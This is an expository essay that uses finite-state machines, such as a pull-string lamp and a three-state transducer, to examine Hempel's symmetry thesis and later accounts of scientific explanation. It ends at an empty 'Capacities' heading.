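# Explanation without prediction: knowing a machine's rules but not its internal state

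## Rules, states and predictions

A finite-state machine is a mathematical model of a device that receives inputs one at a time and is always in one of finitely many internal conditions, called states. An input can change the state. If the device also gives an output for each input, the model is a finite-state transducer ("machine" for short). It can describe many ordinary devices, such as a ticket barrier or a digital watch. Forcada (2002), in *Neural Networks*, traces the idea to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about idealised nerve cells. In the 1950s engineers used it to design circuits, and Mealy (1955), in *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits*, gave them formal procedures to replace the more intuitive ones they knew. The version in which the output depends on both the state and the input is now called a Mealy machine.

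A person can know all of a machine's rules and still be unable to predict its next output, because the same input can produce different outputs depending on the machine's internal state. Once the output has appeared, the same rules often make it easy to explain. Philosophers of science and computer scientists have both studied how far the ability to explain can exceed the ability to predict in such cases, and what a person would need to know to do both.

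### Two functions and a starting state

A finite-state transducer consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set I of inputs, a finite set O of outputs, a transition function δ and an output function λ. When the machine is in state s and receives input i, it outputs λ(s, i) and moves to state δ(s, i).

Choose a starting state s₀ and a sequence of inputs i₁, i₂, and so on. Then for every step t

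sₜ = δ(sₜ₋₁, iₜ) and oₜ = λ(sₜ₋₁, iₜ).

The resulting sequence of states and outputs is called a run, and no part of it is left to chance. In *Experiments with Finite State Machines*, Saranakomana (1975) puts both functions into one table. She says that this table describes the machine completely, and that the outputs follow from the inputs if one knows the initial state. The table does not contain the initial state, so it has to be known separately.

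Textbooks differ on whether the starting state belongs to the machine. Forcada lists it as part of the definition. The entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, nLab's *Mealy machine*, adds it only as something that definitions "often" include. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, leave it out on purpose, because they care about what an experimenter can infer from outside. In their small example the input sequence a, a, b produces 0011, 0100 or 1000, depending on which of three states the machine was in. (There is one digit more than there are inputs because their kind of machine also shows an output before the first input arrives.)

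Whether the definition of a machine includes its starting state affects what someone who knows the machine can predict. If the state is included, knowing the machine means knowing a fact about one particular device at one particular moment, and every later output follows from the inputs. If it is left out, the rules hold for every copy of the machine at all times, and the state is a further fact that has to be learned separately. Only δ and λ count as the rules here, because leaving out the state makes the problem visible.

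A machine's internal state is everything inside it, besides the present input, that affects its present or later outputs. Saranakomana treats two states as equivalent when every possible input sequence produces the same outputs from both, and she reduces a nine-state example to five by merging equivalent states. An observer does not need to tell equivalent states apart to predict the machine's outputs.

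### The lamp

Saranakomana's first illustration is a lamp that turns on at one pull of a string and off at the next. As a transducer, the lamp has two states, on and off, and two inputs, a pull and no pull. A pull flips the state, and no pull leaves it unchanged. The output is the resulting light. Each cell of the table gives the next state, then the output.

| Present state | Pull | No pull |
| --- | --- | --- |
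| off | on, light | off, dark |
| on | off, dark | on, light |

Forcada describes the same machine in a different form. It reads a string of 0s and 1s and, after each digit, outputs E if the number of 1s so far is even or O if it is odd. Given the input 11100101, it outputs OEOOOEEO if it starts in the even state and EOEEEOOE, with every letter swapped, if it starts in the odd state.

Suppose a neighbour knows exactly how the lamp works and can hear the string click through the wall, but cannot see the light. She starts at even odds that the lamp is on. After a pull, the lamp is on only if it was off before, which has probability 1/2. After a step without a pull, it is on only if it was on before, which also has probability 1/2. So she stays at 1/2 however many clicks she hears. If she had started with some other probability p that the lamp was on, she would hold p after every even number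 of pulls and 1 − p after every odd number, so listening would make her no more or less certain of the lamp's state.

She can still tell whether the light was in the same state at any two moments by counting the pulls between them. She lacks only a single yes-or-no fact, which one glimpse of the light through an open door would supply. After that, she could predict every output from the clicks, and if she had kept a record of earlier clicks, she could also work out the light's past states.

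### What an observer may lack

To predict a run from its equations, an observer needs the rules, the present state and the future inputs. The observer may lack any of these, and each lack feels different.

A visitor who doesn't know the rules may see that the lamp is lit and know that somebody is about to pull the string, but not know whether the pull will darken the lamp or make it brighter. Someone who knows the rules but not whether the lamp is lit is in the neighbour's position. An observer who knows both the rules and the state, but not the future inputs, can only make conditional predictions, such as that the room will go dark if somebody pulls the string.

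That last kind of ignorance also wears away knowledge of the state. Suppose the observer sees that the lamp is on, then leaves, and at each later step somebody pulls the string with probability q, independently of what happened before. Each step shrinks the observer's edge over even odds by a factor of 1 − 2q, so the probability that the lamp is on after n steps is

½ + ½(1 − 2q)ⁿ.

With one chance in ten of a pull, this has fallen to about 55% after ten steps. An observer who hears the pulls as they happen never suffers this loss. (Nor does the state have to be known in every case. An observer with the rules can predict the next output with certainty exactly when every state still open gives the same output for the coming input.)

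What the observer sees while the machine runs also matters. The neighbour sees only inputs. Saranakomana's experimenter has the machine's table, chooses the inputs and watches the outputs, but may not look inside. He does better than the neighbour with the lamp, since he can work out its state from any output, but not with every machine.

### The three-state machine

This machine has states A, B and C, inputs x, y and z, and outputs 0 and 1. Inputs x and y both lead to A from every state, though with different outputs. Input z moves the machine from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, always with output 0. Each cell again gives the next state and then the output.

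| Present state | x | y | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A, 0 | A, 0 | B, 0 |
| B | A, 0 | A, 1 | C, 0 |
| C | A, 1 | A, 1 | A, 0 |

Here is what happens from each starting state when the inputs are z, x, z, y.

| Start | After z | After x | After z | After y | Outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | A | B | A | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| B | C | A | B | A | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| C | A | A | B | A | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

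Suppose an observer knows the table, gives each starting state probability 1/3, and sees only the inputs. The first output is certain to be 0, since z gives 0 from every state. The second output is 1 with probability 1/3, because x gives 1 only from C, and the machine is in C at that point only if it began in B. After the x, the machine is in A wherever it began, so the observer can predict every later output as long as the inputs are known.

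Seeing the outputs as well would not have helped with any of these predictions. The output of z is always 0, and the outputs of x and y give information only about the state the machine has just left, by which time it is in A regardless. Predicting the lamp requires seeing its outputs, because the inputs alone cannot settle its state, whereas the inputs are enough to predict this machine. The outputs do help identify the state in which the run began. A 1 in second place shows that it was B, while a 0 leaves both A and C possible.

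An observer who has the rules and the inputs, but not the starting state, can still list the state the machine would now be in for each possible start. Zou and Tang (2026) worked out in *Trace as State* how much memory such a list can take. If the starting state comes before the inputs, the observer only has to track one current state, which takes log₂|S| bits, rounded up. If it comes after them, there are |S| to the power |S| possible lists, and in the worst case the observer needs |S| log₂|S| bits, also rounded up. For three states, that means 27 lists and 5 bits, compared with 2 bits when the starting state comes first. The three-state machine needs only 3 bits for its list, because its inputs can only rotate the states or send them all to the same one, so only six lists can occur. The lamp has just two lists, one for an even number of pulls and one for an odd number. With many states,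 an observer who learns the starting state last can need far more memory than one who learns it first.

### Neural networks as machines with states

An artificial neural network consists of simple connected units, each of which combines numbers from other units and passes on a result. The weights are the strengths of the connections. In the simplest design that Forcada describes, a unit switches on when the weights of its connections from active units, plus a constant, add up to more than zero. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights until the network performs well, so people specify "how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The activations are the numbers that the units take on while the network processes a particular input. A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every token that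 might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, each with its own integer in a fixed vocabulary. The weights normally stay fixed after training and, like δ and λ, determine what follows from a given state and input. The activations act as the state, because they vary with the earlier text and can make the same new token have different effects.

The comparison has some mathematics behind it. Forcada reports a theorem that Marvin Minsky proved in 1967: some neural network can simulate any finite-state machine. Minsky's construction uses one unit for each combination of state and input, and one for each output. The lamp would need four plus two, and the three-state machine nine plus two. For language models, *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) gives the processing of one token as

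(hₜ, oₜ) = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is the new token and hₜ is the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the tokens so far. This is δ and λ in a single line.

The result oₜ leads to a set of probabilities, and the software usually draws the next token at random from them, so somebody who knew the weights and the whole text could often give only the probability of each possible next token. The cache grows with the text, and the number of states is finite only because, as Zou and Tang point out, the length of the text and the precision of the numbers are both limited. The state of a deployed model is harder to locate, since the user may not be able to see some of the text.

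The rules can also come as a file of weights, which *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes as "a long list of floating-point numbers". In its experiments, Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, received the complete weights of small image-classifying networks as text and had to work out which dataset each network had been trained on, with no means of running them. Several of the claims it made after tracing only part of a network turned out to be false when checked against the weights. Someone who has the weights knows the rules less well than someone who has a table like the two above, where anyone can find the right row.

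### The question

Suppose the three-state machine receives x and outputs 1. The observer sees from the table that x gives 1 only in state C, and concludes that the machine was in C. The 1 follows with certainty from that state and the rules. This looks like a good explanation, and it derives an event from laws and particular conditions, which is the form Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, assigned to both explanation and prediction. But before the output appeared, when each state was equally likely, the same observer with the same table could have assigned the 1 a probability of only one in three.

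When does knowing δ and λ let an observer explain an output that has occurred, when does it let her predict one that has not, and what else must she know in each case?

What an observer can predict or explain depends on what is missing. An observer who lacks only the future inputs can still say what each possible input would do, and can explain what happened once the actual input is on record. When the state is missing, whether the observer can work it out depends on the machine. A single x or y is enough in the three-state machine, but no amount of counting pulls is enough in the lamp. When the rules are missing, the observer has to infer them from behaviour, which may fit several machines. Somebody who sees a lit lamp go dark at a pull may be looking at the two-state lamp, or at one with a third, dimmer setting that comes on at the next pull.

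## Hempel's account of explanation applied to machines with states

On the covering-law account, to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected, given the laws and the circumstances. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim first set out this account in detail in *The Logic of Explanation* (1948). In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel extended it and replied to critics, some of whom had objected that people can often explain what they could not have predicted. The observer who sees the three-state machine output a 1, and only then works out which state it was in, seems to be in this position.

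### Laws, conditions and an output

Hempel treats an explanation as an argument whose conclusion, E, describes the event to be explained. The premises are statements C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ about particular conditions and general laws L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ. He calls such an argument deductive-nomological ("nomological" means having to do with laws). Hempel and Oppenheim require that E follow logically from the premises, and that the premises include at least one general law without which E would not follow. The premises must also be testable and true.

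One of Hempel's examples comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who was washing dishes and put some hot glasses upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew and then shrank. The glasses had trapped cool air, which expanded as the glass warmed it and contracted as the glass cooled. The conditions include the hot glasses and the film of soapy water on the plate, and the laws are those of gases and heat. Hempel points out that the argument needs the laws. "The bubbles grew and then shrank" entails "the bubbles grew" but doesn't explain why they grew.

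For a machine with states, δ and λ are the laws, and the state and the inputs are the conditions.

| Part of the argument | Three-state machine |
| --- | --- |
| C₁ | The machine was in state C. |
| C₂ | It received x. |
| L₁ | A machine with this table outputs 1 whenever it receives x in state C. |
| E | The machine output 1. |

If the observer knows the state only at some earlier moment, the argument also needs δ. A machine that starts in B and receives z and then x outputs 1 at the second step, because δ(B, z) = C and λ(C, x) = 1. Later in the same book, Hempel says that one can explain the state of a deterministic system from its state at any earlier time. This output therefore has several correct explanations, one from the state just before it and others from earlier states.

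The lamp's table passes a test for laws that Hempel took from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, though Hempel never found a definition of "law" that satisfied him. Under this test, a law must support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. The generalization that gases expand when heated supports the claim that this gas would have expanded if somebody had heated it, but the fact that every member of a certain school board is bald does not support the claim that Robert Crocker would be bald if he joined. The lamp's table supports the claim that the light would have gone out if somebody had pulled the string.

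However, a real lamp follows its table only while the bulb and the switch work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, Hempel came to stress in papers from 1988 that anyone who applies a theory assumes that nothing outside the theory is interfering. He called these assumptions provisos. Every derivation from δ and λ assumes the proviso that the device still works as its table describes.

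### What the rules explain without a state

Without C₁ and C₂, nothing follows about any particular output. The functions δ and λ are equivalent to a list of conditional statements, each giving the output and next state for one combination of state and input. The list does not specify which combination has occurred. Even for input z, which gives 0 from every state, we need to know that a z arrived before we can derive a 0.

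General patterns follow from the rules alone. The three-state machine can output 1 only when it receives x in state C, or y in state B or C. Each of these cases puts it in state A, where every input gives 0. So a 1 is always followed by a 0, whatever state the machine began in and whatever inputs it receives. Similarly, an even number of pulls always leaves the lamp as it was. Hempel and Oppenheim count derivations like these as explanations, even though all the premises are laws. Their example is deriving the motions of double stars from the laws of celestial mechanics.

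On this account, δ and λ alone explain regularities, but they explain an event only together with the conditions. In *The Place of the Explanation of Particular Facts in Science*, Alston thought that philosophers often confused these two kinds of explanation. He imagines a physicist who comes home exhausted and tells his wife that he has explained 250 cases of moisture forming on glasses of ice water. Alston argues that the story is absurd because research physicists look for laws and try to explain why they hold, rather than working through individual cases. He adds that someone who has established a law may still be unable to explain the particular facts that fall under it, for instance because we cannot currently detect the relevant factors. The state of a closed machine can be such a factor.

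### Premises about the future

Astronomy is the usual example of successful prediction from laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* derives the future position of Mars from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. Hempel points out that even this derivation needs a further premise, that nothing, such as an unexpected comet, will disturb the planet in the meantime. This premise has to cover the whole period up to the predicted moment, so it is partly about the future. Hempel therefore thinks we should take "with a grain of salt" the claim that deterministic laws let us predict the future from the present. He says the same goes for explanation.

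A machine's future inputs correspond to the comet. An astronomer can usually just assume that nothing will interfere, but a machine with inputs is built to respond to interference. To predict whether the lamp will be on at noon tomorrow, someone who can see it now must also know whether the number of pulls before then will be odd or even.

### The symmetry thesis

Hempel and Oppenheim claimed in 1948 that an explanation is not fully adequate unless somebody who had its premises in time could have used them to predict the event. On their view, explanations and predictions have the same logical form and differ in whether the person giving the argument already knows that the event has happened. They therefore regarded as incomplete even an ordinary explanation such as "the car turned over because a tyre burst at high speed", since nobody could have predicted the accident from that information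 alone.

This claim, later known as the symmetry thesis, drew little published criticism for ten years. Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)* dates the change to about 1958, when Michael Scriven and Norwood Russell Hanson began to attack the account. Salmon groups them with Stephen Toulmin as followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who paid close attention to how people ordinarily use words such as "explain". Besides prediction, Scriven disagreed with Hempel about whether an explanation must include a law. If a car's radiator bursts on a freezing night, Scriven would accept "there was no antifreeze in it" as a complete explanation. The law that water expands when it freezes can justify this explanation to somebody who doubts it, but Scriven did not count the law as part of the explanation. Applied to machines, his view would make "it was in C and received x" a complete explanation of a 1, and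 the table would serve only to justify it.

By 1965 Hempel had divided the symmetry thesis into two claims:

- Every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction.
- Every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

Hempel defends the claim that explanations could have served as predictions. For deductive explanations he thinks this is almost trivially true, because the premises entail the event, and anybody who had them beforehand could have derived it. His more general reason is that an acceptable answer to "why did this happen?" must contain good grounds for believing that it did happen. Anybody who had those grounds earlier would have had grounds for expecting it.

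Hempel is less sure that predictions could always serve as explanations. Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks, appear early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a fever, but we would not say that the spots explain the fever. Hempel does not think this settles the matter, because injecting a little of the virus into the cheek might produce the spots without the disease. In that case, "measles always follows Koplik spots" would not be a law, and the prediction would never have had the right form to be an explanation.

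Another difficulty is that some predictions seem to use no laws. A long record of coin tosses is a good basis for predicting the proportion of heads in the next thousand tosses, but it does not explain that proportion. Hempel leaves open whether such a prediction needs a law. On some theories of statistical inference, it tacitly relies on a statistical law about the tosses, which could also explain the result, but on Rudolf Carnap's theory of inductive logic it needs no such law.

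The three-state machine is a harder case for this claim than measles. Its output after a 1 is always 0, so an observer who sees a 1 can deduce that the next output will be 0. Yet the 1 does not seem to explain the 0. The machine outputs 0 because it is in A, and it would have done so even if it had reached A while giving a 0. In the case of the spots, Hempel doubted that there was a law, but here the regularity follows from the table. He could reply that the full argument goes through state A and is a good explanation. That may be right, but then the 1 is only evidence that the machine is in A, and the shorter argument from the 1 to the 0 still predicts the 0 without explaining it.

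### Scriven's and Toulmin's objections

The other claim, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, is the one that Scriven and Toulmin attacked.

Scriven's best-known example is paresis, a brain disease that only syphilis causes. We can explain a patient's paresis by saying that he had syphilis. But only a small proportion of people with syphilis develop paresis, so from the syphilis alone we would have predicted that he would not get it. Hempel replies that syphilis alone is therefore not an adequate explanation, just as buying a ticket does not explain why a particular man won the Irish sweepstakes, even though only people who buy tickets can win.

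The three-state machine has its own version of this dispute. It can output 1 only after an x or a y. Somebody who explains a 1 by saying "it received x" has named something that happened beforehand and that can produce a 1, but with even odds over the states an x produces one only a third of the time. Hempel would say that the explanation leaves out the state. This seems right for the machine, where we know exactly what is missing. It is less obviously right for paresis, where doctors may not know what else distinguishes the patients who develop it, and where most people would still accept syphilis as at least part of the reason. (Some later accounts of explanation drop the demand that an explanation make its event probable.)

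Toulmin objects that biologists regard Darwin's theory as a powerful explanation of the origin of species, but none of them has used it to predict a new one. Hempel answers by separating the story of evolution from the theory of how it works. The story, which includes the appearance and extinction of the dinosaurs, describes what happened but doesn't explain it. The theory of mutation and natural selection does explain, but it can account for the dinosaurs' extinction only with many further hypotheses about their environment and competitors. If those hypotheses were specific enough to make the extinction probable, somebody who had them in advance could have predicted it. In a machine, the story corresponds to a record of a run, the theory to δ and λ, and the further hypotheses to the state and the inputs. Hempel suspects that Toulmin's example persuades people partly because they overestimate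 how much the theory explains without the further hypotheses.

Two more of Scriven's examples have a different structure, because their explanations seem complete. In one, a man kills his unfaithful wife, and we explain this by his intense jealousy. People may have known beforehand that he was jealous, but only the killing showed that he was jealous enough to kill. In the other, a bridge collapses from metal fatigue. Suppose that only an excessive load, outside damage or metal fatigue could have caused the collapse, and that investigators have ruled out the first two and found signs of fatigue. The collapse then shows that the fatigue was severe enough to destroy the bridge, which nobody knew while it was standing.

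Hempel agrees that nobody could have predicted these events from what people knew at the time, but he denies that this refutes his thesis. The thesis is that if somebody had known the premises beforehand, that person could have predicted the event. This conditional can still be true even though nobody knew the premises in Scriven's examples. Scriven also has not shown that the laws of logic or of nature prevent anybody from finding out such things in advance. Hempel thinks the obstacle is practical and may be temporary.

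### Self-evidencing explanations

Hempel nevertheless thought that Scriven had noticed something important. He called an explanation self-evidencing if the event it explains is the only available evidence for one of its premises, or an indispensable part of that evidence. In one of his examples, astronomers explain the dark lines in a star's spectrum by saying that the star's atmosphere contains certain elements, and the lines may be their only evidence that it does.

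His fullest example is skin cancer. Strong ultraviolet radiation causes it in some people but not in most, so one cannot predict that somebody will develop it just from knowing that she has been exposed. Hempel supposes that some people are radiation-sensitive, meaning that they develop cancer when exposed to strong radiation. The explanation then has three premises:

- The patient received strong ultraviolet radiation.
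- She is radiation-sensitive.
- Radiation-sensitive people develop skin cancer when they receive strong ultraviolet radiation.

These premises entail that she develops cancer. Before she is ill, her doctor knows about the exposure but has no reason to think she is sensitive. Once she has cancer, the exposure and the cancer together are evidence that she is. If somebody invented an independent test for sensitivity, the doctor could use it beforehand and predict the cancer with the same argument.

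The three-state machine works in the same way, with the state in place of sensitivity. With each state equally likely, an observer gives a 1 after x a probability of only 1/3. Once she has seen the 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(C | x, 1) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1.

She now has the premise about the state that she lacked. The same calculation for each possible input and output gives this table.

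| Input and output | Probability beforehand | What the output shows about the state | Can she explain it afterwards? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x, 1 | 1/3 | it was C | yes, using the output as evidence |
| x, 0 | 2/3 | it was A or B | yes, using the output as evidence |
| y, 1 | 2/3 | it was B or C | yes, using the output as evidence |
| y, 0 | 1/3 | it was A | yes, using the output as evidence |
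| z, 0 | 1 | nothing | yes, without that evidence |

An explanation can be self-evidencing even if the output was likely. When x gives 0, the observer had reason to expect the 0 but could not have been sure, and she learns only from the 0 that the machine was not in C. She also doesn't need to know the exact state to explain an output. "The machine was in B or C" and λ together entail that y gives 1. She learns nothing about the state from the output of z, but she doesn't need to, because z gives 0 from every state.

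Hempel's account allows an observer to infer the state from the output and then explain the output by the state. Hempel says this would be circular if she were trying to prove that the machine output 1, but someone who asks why it output 1 already accepts that it did. The output is evidence for one of the explanation's premises, but it is not a premise. He adds that this evidence can be very strong when the background theory implies that the event happens only if the premise is true. In the three-state machine, input x gives output 1 only in state C, so the observer can be as sure of the state as she is of the table and of what she saw.

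A worse way to explain an event afterwards is to invent a condition whose only content is that it produces the event. Hempel and Oppenheim warned in 1948 that it is easy to make up motives for an action once somebody has performed it. They asked that the motives be testable and that general laws connect them to the action. "Jealous enough to kill" comes close to failing this test, and so does "radiation-sensitive" as long as nobody has another way to detect it. State C does better because the table also specifies what the machine would have done in C if it had received y or z, and limits what could have happened earlier. The machine can enter C only from B, on input z, so if it had already been running, the input before the x must have been a z. The observer can check this against a record of the inputs.

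Everyday explanations often omit the premise about the state. "The light went out because somebody pulled the string" mentions neither the rule nor the state. Hempel calls such explanations elliptical and thinks they are harmless when everybody can fill in what is missing. Here, "went out" implies that the lamp had been on. The neighbour behind the wall could not have predicted that the pull would put the light out, but once somebody tells her that it did, she can explain why.

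### In what sense this is explanation without prediction

The observer knows the same rules and the same input before and after the machine outputs 1. Her only new information is the output, from which she can infer the state and complete an argument that she could not complete before. She can therefore explain an event that she could not have predicted with confidence.

But her final argument could also have been a prediction. Suppose a second observer had just given the machine the inputs x, z and z. The x takes it to A from any state, and the two z's take it to B and then to C. He would have known that it was in C, so when the next x came, he would have predicted the 1 from the same premises that she later uses to explain it. Hempel's conditional thesis still holds because the two observers use the same argument and differ only in what they knew and when.

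Hempel's defence succeeds, but it makes the thesis weaker than it may sound. The thesis allows for an observer who can explain every output after seeing it but predict hardly any. It also leaves open how often anyone could have known the premises in advance, which for a machine depends on its table. Edward Moore proved in the 1950s that for some machines no experiment from outside can reveal the starting state. An observer who is not allowed to open such a machine therefore faces more than the practical and temporary obstacle that Hempel had in mind, although someone who could look inside would still satisfy his condition.

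Explaining an event afterwards also requires a hidden condition that the event can reveal. Hanson argued that quantum theory cannot predict when a radioactive atom will emit a particle but can explain the emission completely once it has occurred. Hempel disagreed. If the laws give the emission only a certain probability, they give it the same probability afterwards, and adding the emission itself to the premises would make the explanation circular. The 1 from the three-state machine is different because it shows that the machine was in state C, which together with the rule entails the 1. An atom's decay cannot reveal a comparable state if no hidden condition determines when the atom decays.

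### Rescher's discrete state systems

Rescher (1963) brought machines directly into this dispute in *Discrete State Systems, Markov Chains, and Problems in the Theory*, which used a simple kind of system, the discrete state system, to study explanation and prediction. Such a system is always in one of several states, remains in each for some finite time, and then moves to another (or to the same one again) according to fixed laws. The laws may be deterministic or may give only the probability of each next state. Rescher chose these systems because one can analyse their behaviour over time easily and very precisely. Hempel mentions digital computers and radioactive atoms in successive stages of decay among the examples.

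Unlike a finite-state transducer, such a system has no separate inputs and outputs. But a transducer can turn into one if an observer stops tracking its inputs. Although the lamp follows a deterministic rule, if somebody pulls the string with probability 1/10 at each step, an observer who sees only the light will see it change with probability 1/10.

Hempel used a three-state system of Rescher's kind to show that true laws and true information can lead to opposite predictions. From S₁ the system goes to S₂ with probability 0.99 and to S₃ with probability 0.01. From S₂ it always goes to S₃, and it never stays in S₃ for two steps in a row. A system in S₁ can therefore be in S₃ two steps later only by going through S₂, which has a probability of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.

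Suppose the system is in S₁ at time 1 and makes the rare move, which puts it in S₃ at time 2. Someone who uses only its state at time 1 will predict, with probability 0.99, that it will be in S₃ at time 3, but someone who uses its state at time 2 will predict that it certainly will not be. Both predictions follow from the same laws and start from a true statement about the system.

The problem affects explanations too, because whatever happens at time 3, somebody could pick the state that makes it look expected and offer that as the explanation. Hempel calls this the ambiguity of statistical explanation. His example is a warm 27 November at Stanford. If 95% of November days there are warm and sunny, the weather was to be expected. But if the day before was cold and rainy, and only 20% of days after a cold and rainy one are warm and sunny, the weather was unexpected. Deductive explanations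 do not have this problem, because true premises cannot entail contradictory conclusions.

### Maximal specificity

To choose between such arguments, Hempel introduced the requirement of maximal specificity. Suppose someone explains why a case has the property G by saying that it belongs to a class F, in which the probability of G is r. If the premises, together with everything scientists accept at the time, place the case in a narrower class within F, they must also imply that the probability of G in that narrower class is r. An explanation may leave out only information that makes no difference to the probability.

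In Hempel's example, the prediction from time 1 treats the system as one that was in S₁ two steps before time 3. But we also know that it was in S₃ one step before time 3, and a system with both properties has probability 0 of being in S₃ at time 3. The prediction from time 1 therefore fails the requirement. The prediction from time 2 passes because the system never goes from S₃ to S₃, whatever state came before. The laws specify what each state implies, but it is up to the observer to apply them to the latest state she knows.

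The requirement has one exception, for probabilities that are true by mathematics alone. Once we know that a case has G, we can always place it in the class of F's that have G, where the probability of G is trivially 1. Without the exception, this would disqualify every statistical explanation that gives a known event a probability below 1.

The exception does not cover what an observer learns about a machine's state. Suppose a warehouse holds three-state machines, a third of them in each state, and one machine receives y and outputs 1. The output and the table together show that this machine was in B or C, and every machine in B or C outputs 1 when it receives y. This probability of 1 depends on λ, not on mathematics alone. The statistical explanation, that two-thirds of the machines output 1 when they receive y, therefore fails the requirement, and the self-evidencing explanation should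 replace it.

Hempel concluded that whether a statistical explanation of an event is acceptable depends on what else people know. For instance, radon has a half-life of 3.82 days, so after 7.64 days a sample of 10 milligrams should have shrunk to about 2.5. If it has, the half-life normally explains why. But if somebody measured 2.7 milligrams an hour before the end, which is possible but very unlikely, that explanation is no longer acceptable, because the sample must have decayed unusually fast in the last hour. A deductive explanation with true premises remains acceptable when people learn more. An observer who has a machine's correct state can therefore keep her explanation, while one who knows only the probabilities of its states may have to give hers up when she learns the state.

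### Later states and earlier ones

Rescher thought that explanation and prediction still differed in form. On his definitions, an argument that explains a system's state at time t may use the system's states at earlier or later times, while an argument that predicts it may use only earlier states. Every prediction is therefore also an explanation, but an explanation that uses later states could not have been a prediction.

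His reason was that a premise about a later state doesn't help a forecaster. If she can work out the later state from past states and the laws, she can predict directly from them without the premise. If she can't, she has no grounds for the premise when she makes the prediction.

Hempel replied that this, like Scriven's point, is about evidence. Somebody who had written down the premises before t could have derived the state at t from them, even without good grounds for believing them. He also pointed out that the reasoning behind the restriction, applied consistently, would rule out too much. Even the best astronomical predictions assume that nothing will interfere, and astronomers do not derive that assumption from past states. Predictions about a machine can likewise assume its future inputs. If the neighbour has seen the lamp once and knows that somebody will pull the string exactly twice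 this evening, she can predict whether it will be on at midnight, although she cannot derive the pulls from the lamp's laws.

Hempel seems right that Rescher's restriction concerns what people can know in time. But inferring earlier states from later ones raises a doubt about Hempel's own account. If we find the three-state machine in C just after an input, we can deduce that it was in B before, since the machine can only enter C from B. This deduction uses a law and a true condition, as Hempel requires, but it does not seem to explain why the machine was in B.

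One cannot always reason backwards in this way either. Hanson had claimed that every respectable prediction has a matching inference from the later state to the earlier one. Hempel's counterexample is a system with three states, in which S₁ and S₂ both always lead to S₃, and S₃ leads to each of them with probability 1/2. Somebody who knows that the system is in S₁ can predict with certainty that it will be in S₃ next, but somebody who finds it in S₃ cannot tell whether it came from S₁ or S₂.

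The three-state machine loses information about its previous state in the same way whenever it receives x or y, while the lamp never does. An observer who finds the machine in A after an x learns nothing from this about its previous state, and has to rely on a record of the output.

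## Accounts of explanation that do not require prediction

On Hempel's account, some events have no explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* gives the example of a man who smokes two packs a day for forty years and develops lung cancer. Smoking that much does not make lung cancer probable, so a statistical law about smoking cannot explain his illness. Hempel could answer as he did about skin cancer, by supposing a further condition that made the illness likely. But this seems to assume that every event has a determining cause, which is doubtful.

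Several philosophers therefore dropped the requirement that an explanation show that the event was to be expected. They disagreed about what should replace it, and their accounts differ in how much an observer who knows only a machine's rules can explain.

### Improbable events

Wesley Salmon's statistical-relevance model treats an explanation as information about what affects an event's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides this information into three parts, illustrated here with a lamp that lights up at a pull, taken from a warehouse where half the lamps are on.

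| Part of the explanation | Lamp |
| --- | --- |
| Probability of the outcome in the whole population | 1/2 of the lamps light up at a pull |
| Groups that differ in this probability | lamps that were off: 1; lamps that were on: 0 |
| Group to which this case belongs | this lamp was off |

The rules give the observer the groups and their probabilities, but she needs to know this lamp's state to place it in a group. She can't stop at "it had a chance of 1/2", because Salmon requires groups that no further relevant factor could divide, and the population can be divided by state. In a deterministic machine, every group that results has a probability of 0 or 1. So although Salmon allows explanations of improbable events, this does not help an observer who doesn't know the state.

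Salmon's model does help if the machine itself is random. Suppose the switch has a genuinely random part, so that one pull in a hundred does nothing, and a lit lamp stays lit after a pull. On Salmon's model, we explain this by saying that the lamp was on, the switch was pulled, and such lamps stay lit with probability 0.01. The same information would have explained the lamp going out. Salmon accepted this consequence, although he knew many people would find it odd. He reasoned that nothing further distinguishes the rare outcome from the common one, so we understand both equally well.

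In 1978, Peter Railton proposed an account closer to Hempel's. To explain why a uranium nucleus decayed, he would derive the probability of decay from quantum theory, describe how the particle escapes, and then add that the nucleus did decay. That last statement does not follow from the derivation. For the random switch, one would describe the unreliable part, derive the probability of one in a hundred, and add that this was one of those times. A rule table that listed only the probability would not be enough, because it would leave out the process.

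Salmon later gave processes an even larger role. On his causal-mechanical model, one explains an event by tracing the physical processes that led to it and the points where they met and changed each other. A process counts as causal if it can carry a mark along, as a moving baseball carries a scuff. To explain why the lamp went out, one follows the pull along the string to the switch and describes how the switch broke the current. The lamp's table leaves out these processes, so it fits a lamp with a ratchet, one with a chip, and one whose string rings a bell for a person who works a switch in the cellar.

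Salmon concluded that even a being who could predict everything from the laws and the initial conditions would lack scientific understanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought this because such a being could not tell real causal processes from sequences like the sweep of a searchlight beam across the sky, in which the earlier positions do not cause the later ones. If he was right, somebody who knew the lamp's table and its state could predict every output without being able to explain any of them.

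But tracing processes also leaves out which features of a process are relevant to its outcome. Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that a billiard cue gives the ball chalk as well as momentum, and the moving ball carries both. Salmon's model does not show that the momentum explains where the ball goes and the chalk does not. Similarly, paint on the lamp's string moves with every pull but does not affect the light. The lamp's table does better here, because it makes the light depend only on the pulls and the state. In 1997 Salmon conceded that an explanation needs facts about relevance as well as processes.

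### Capacities

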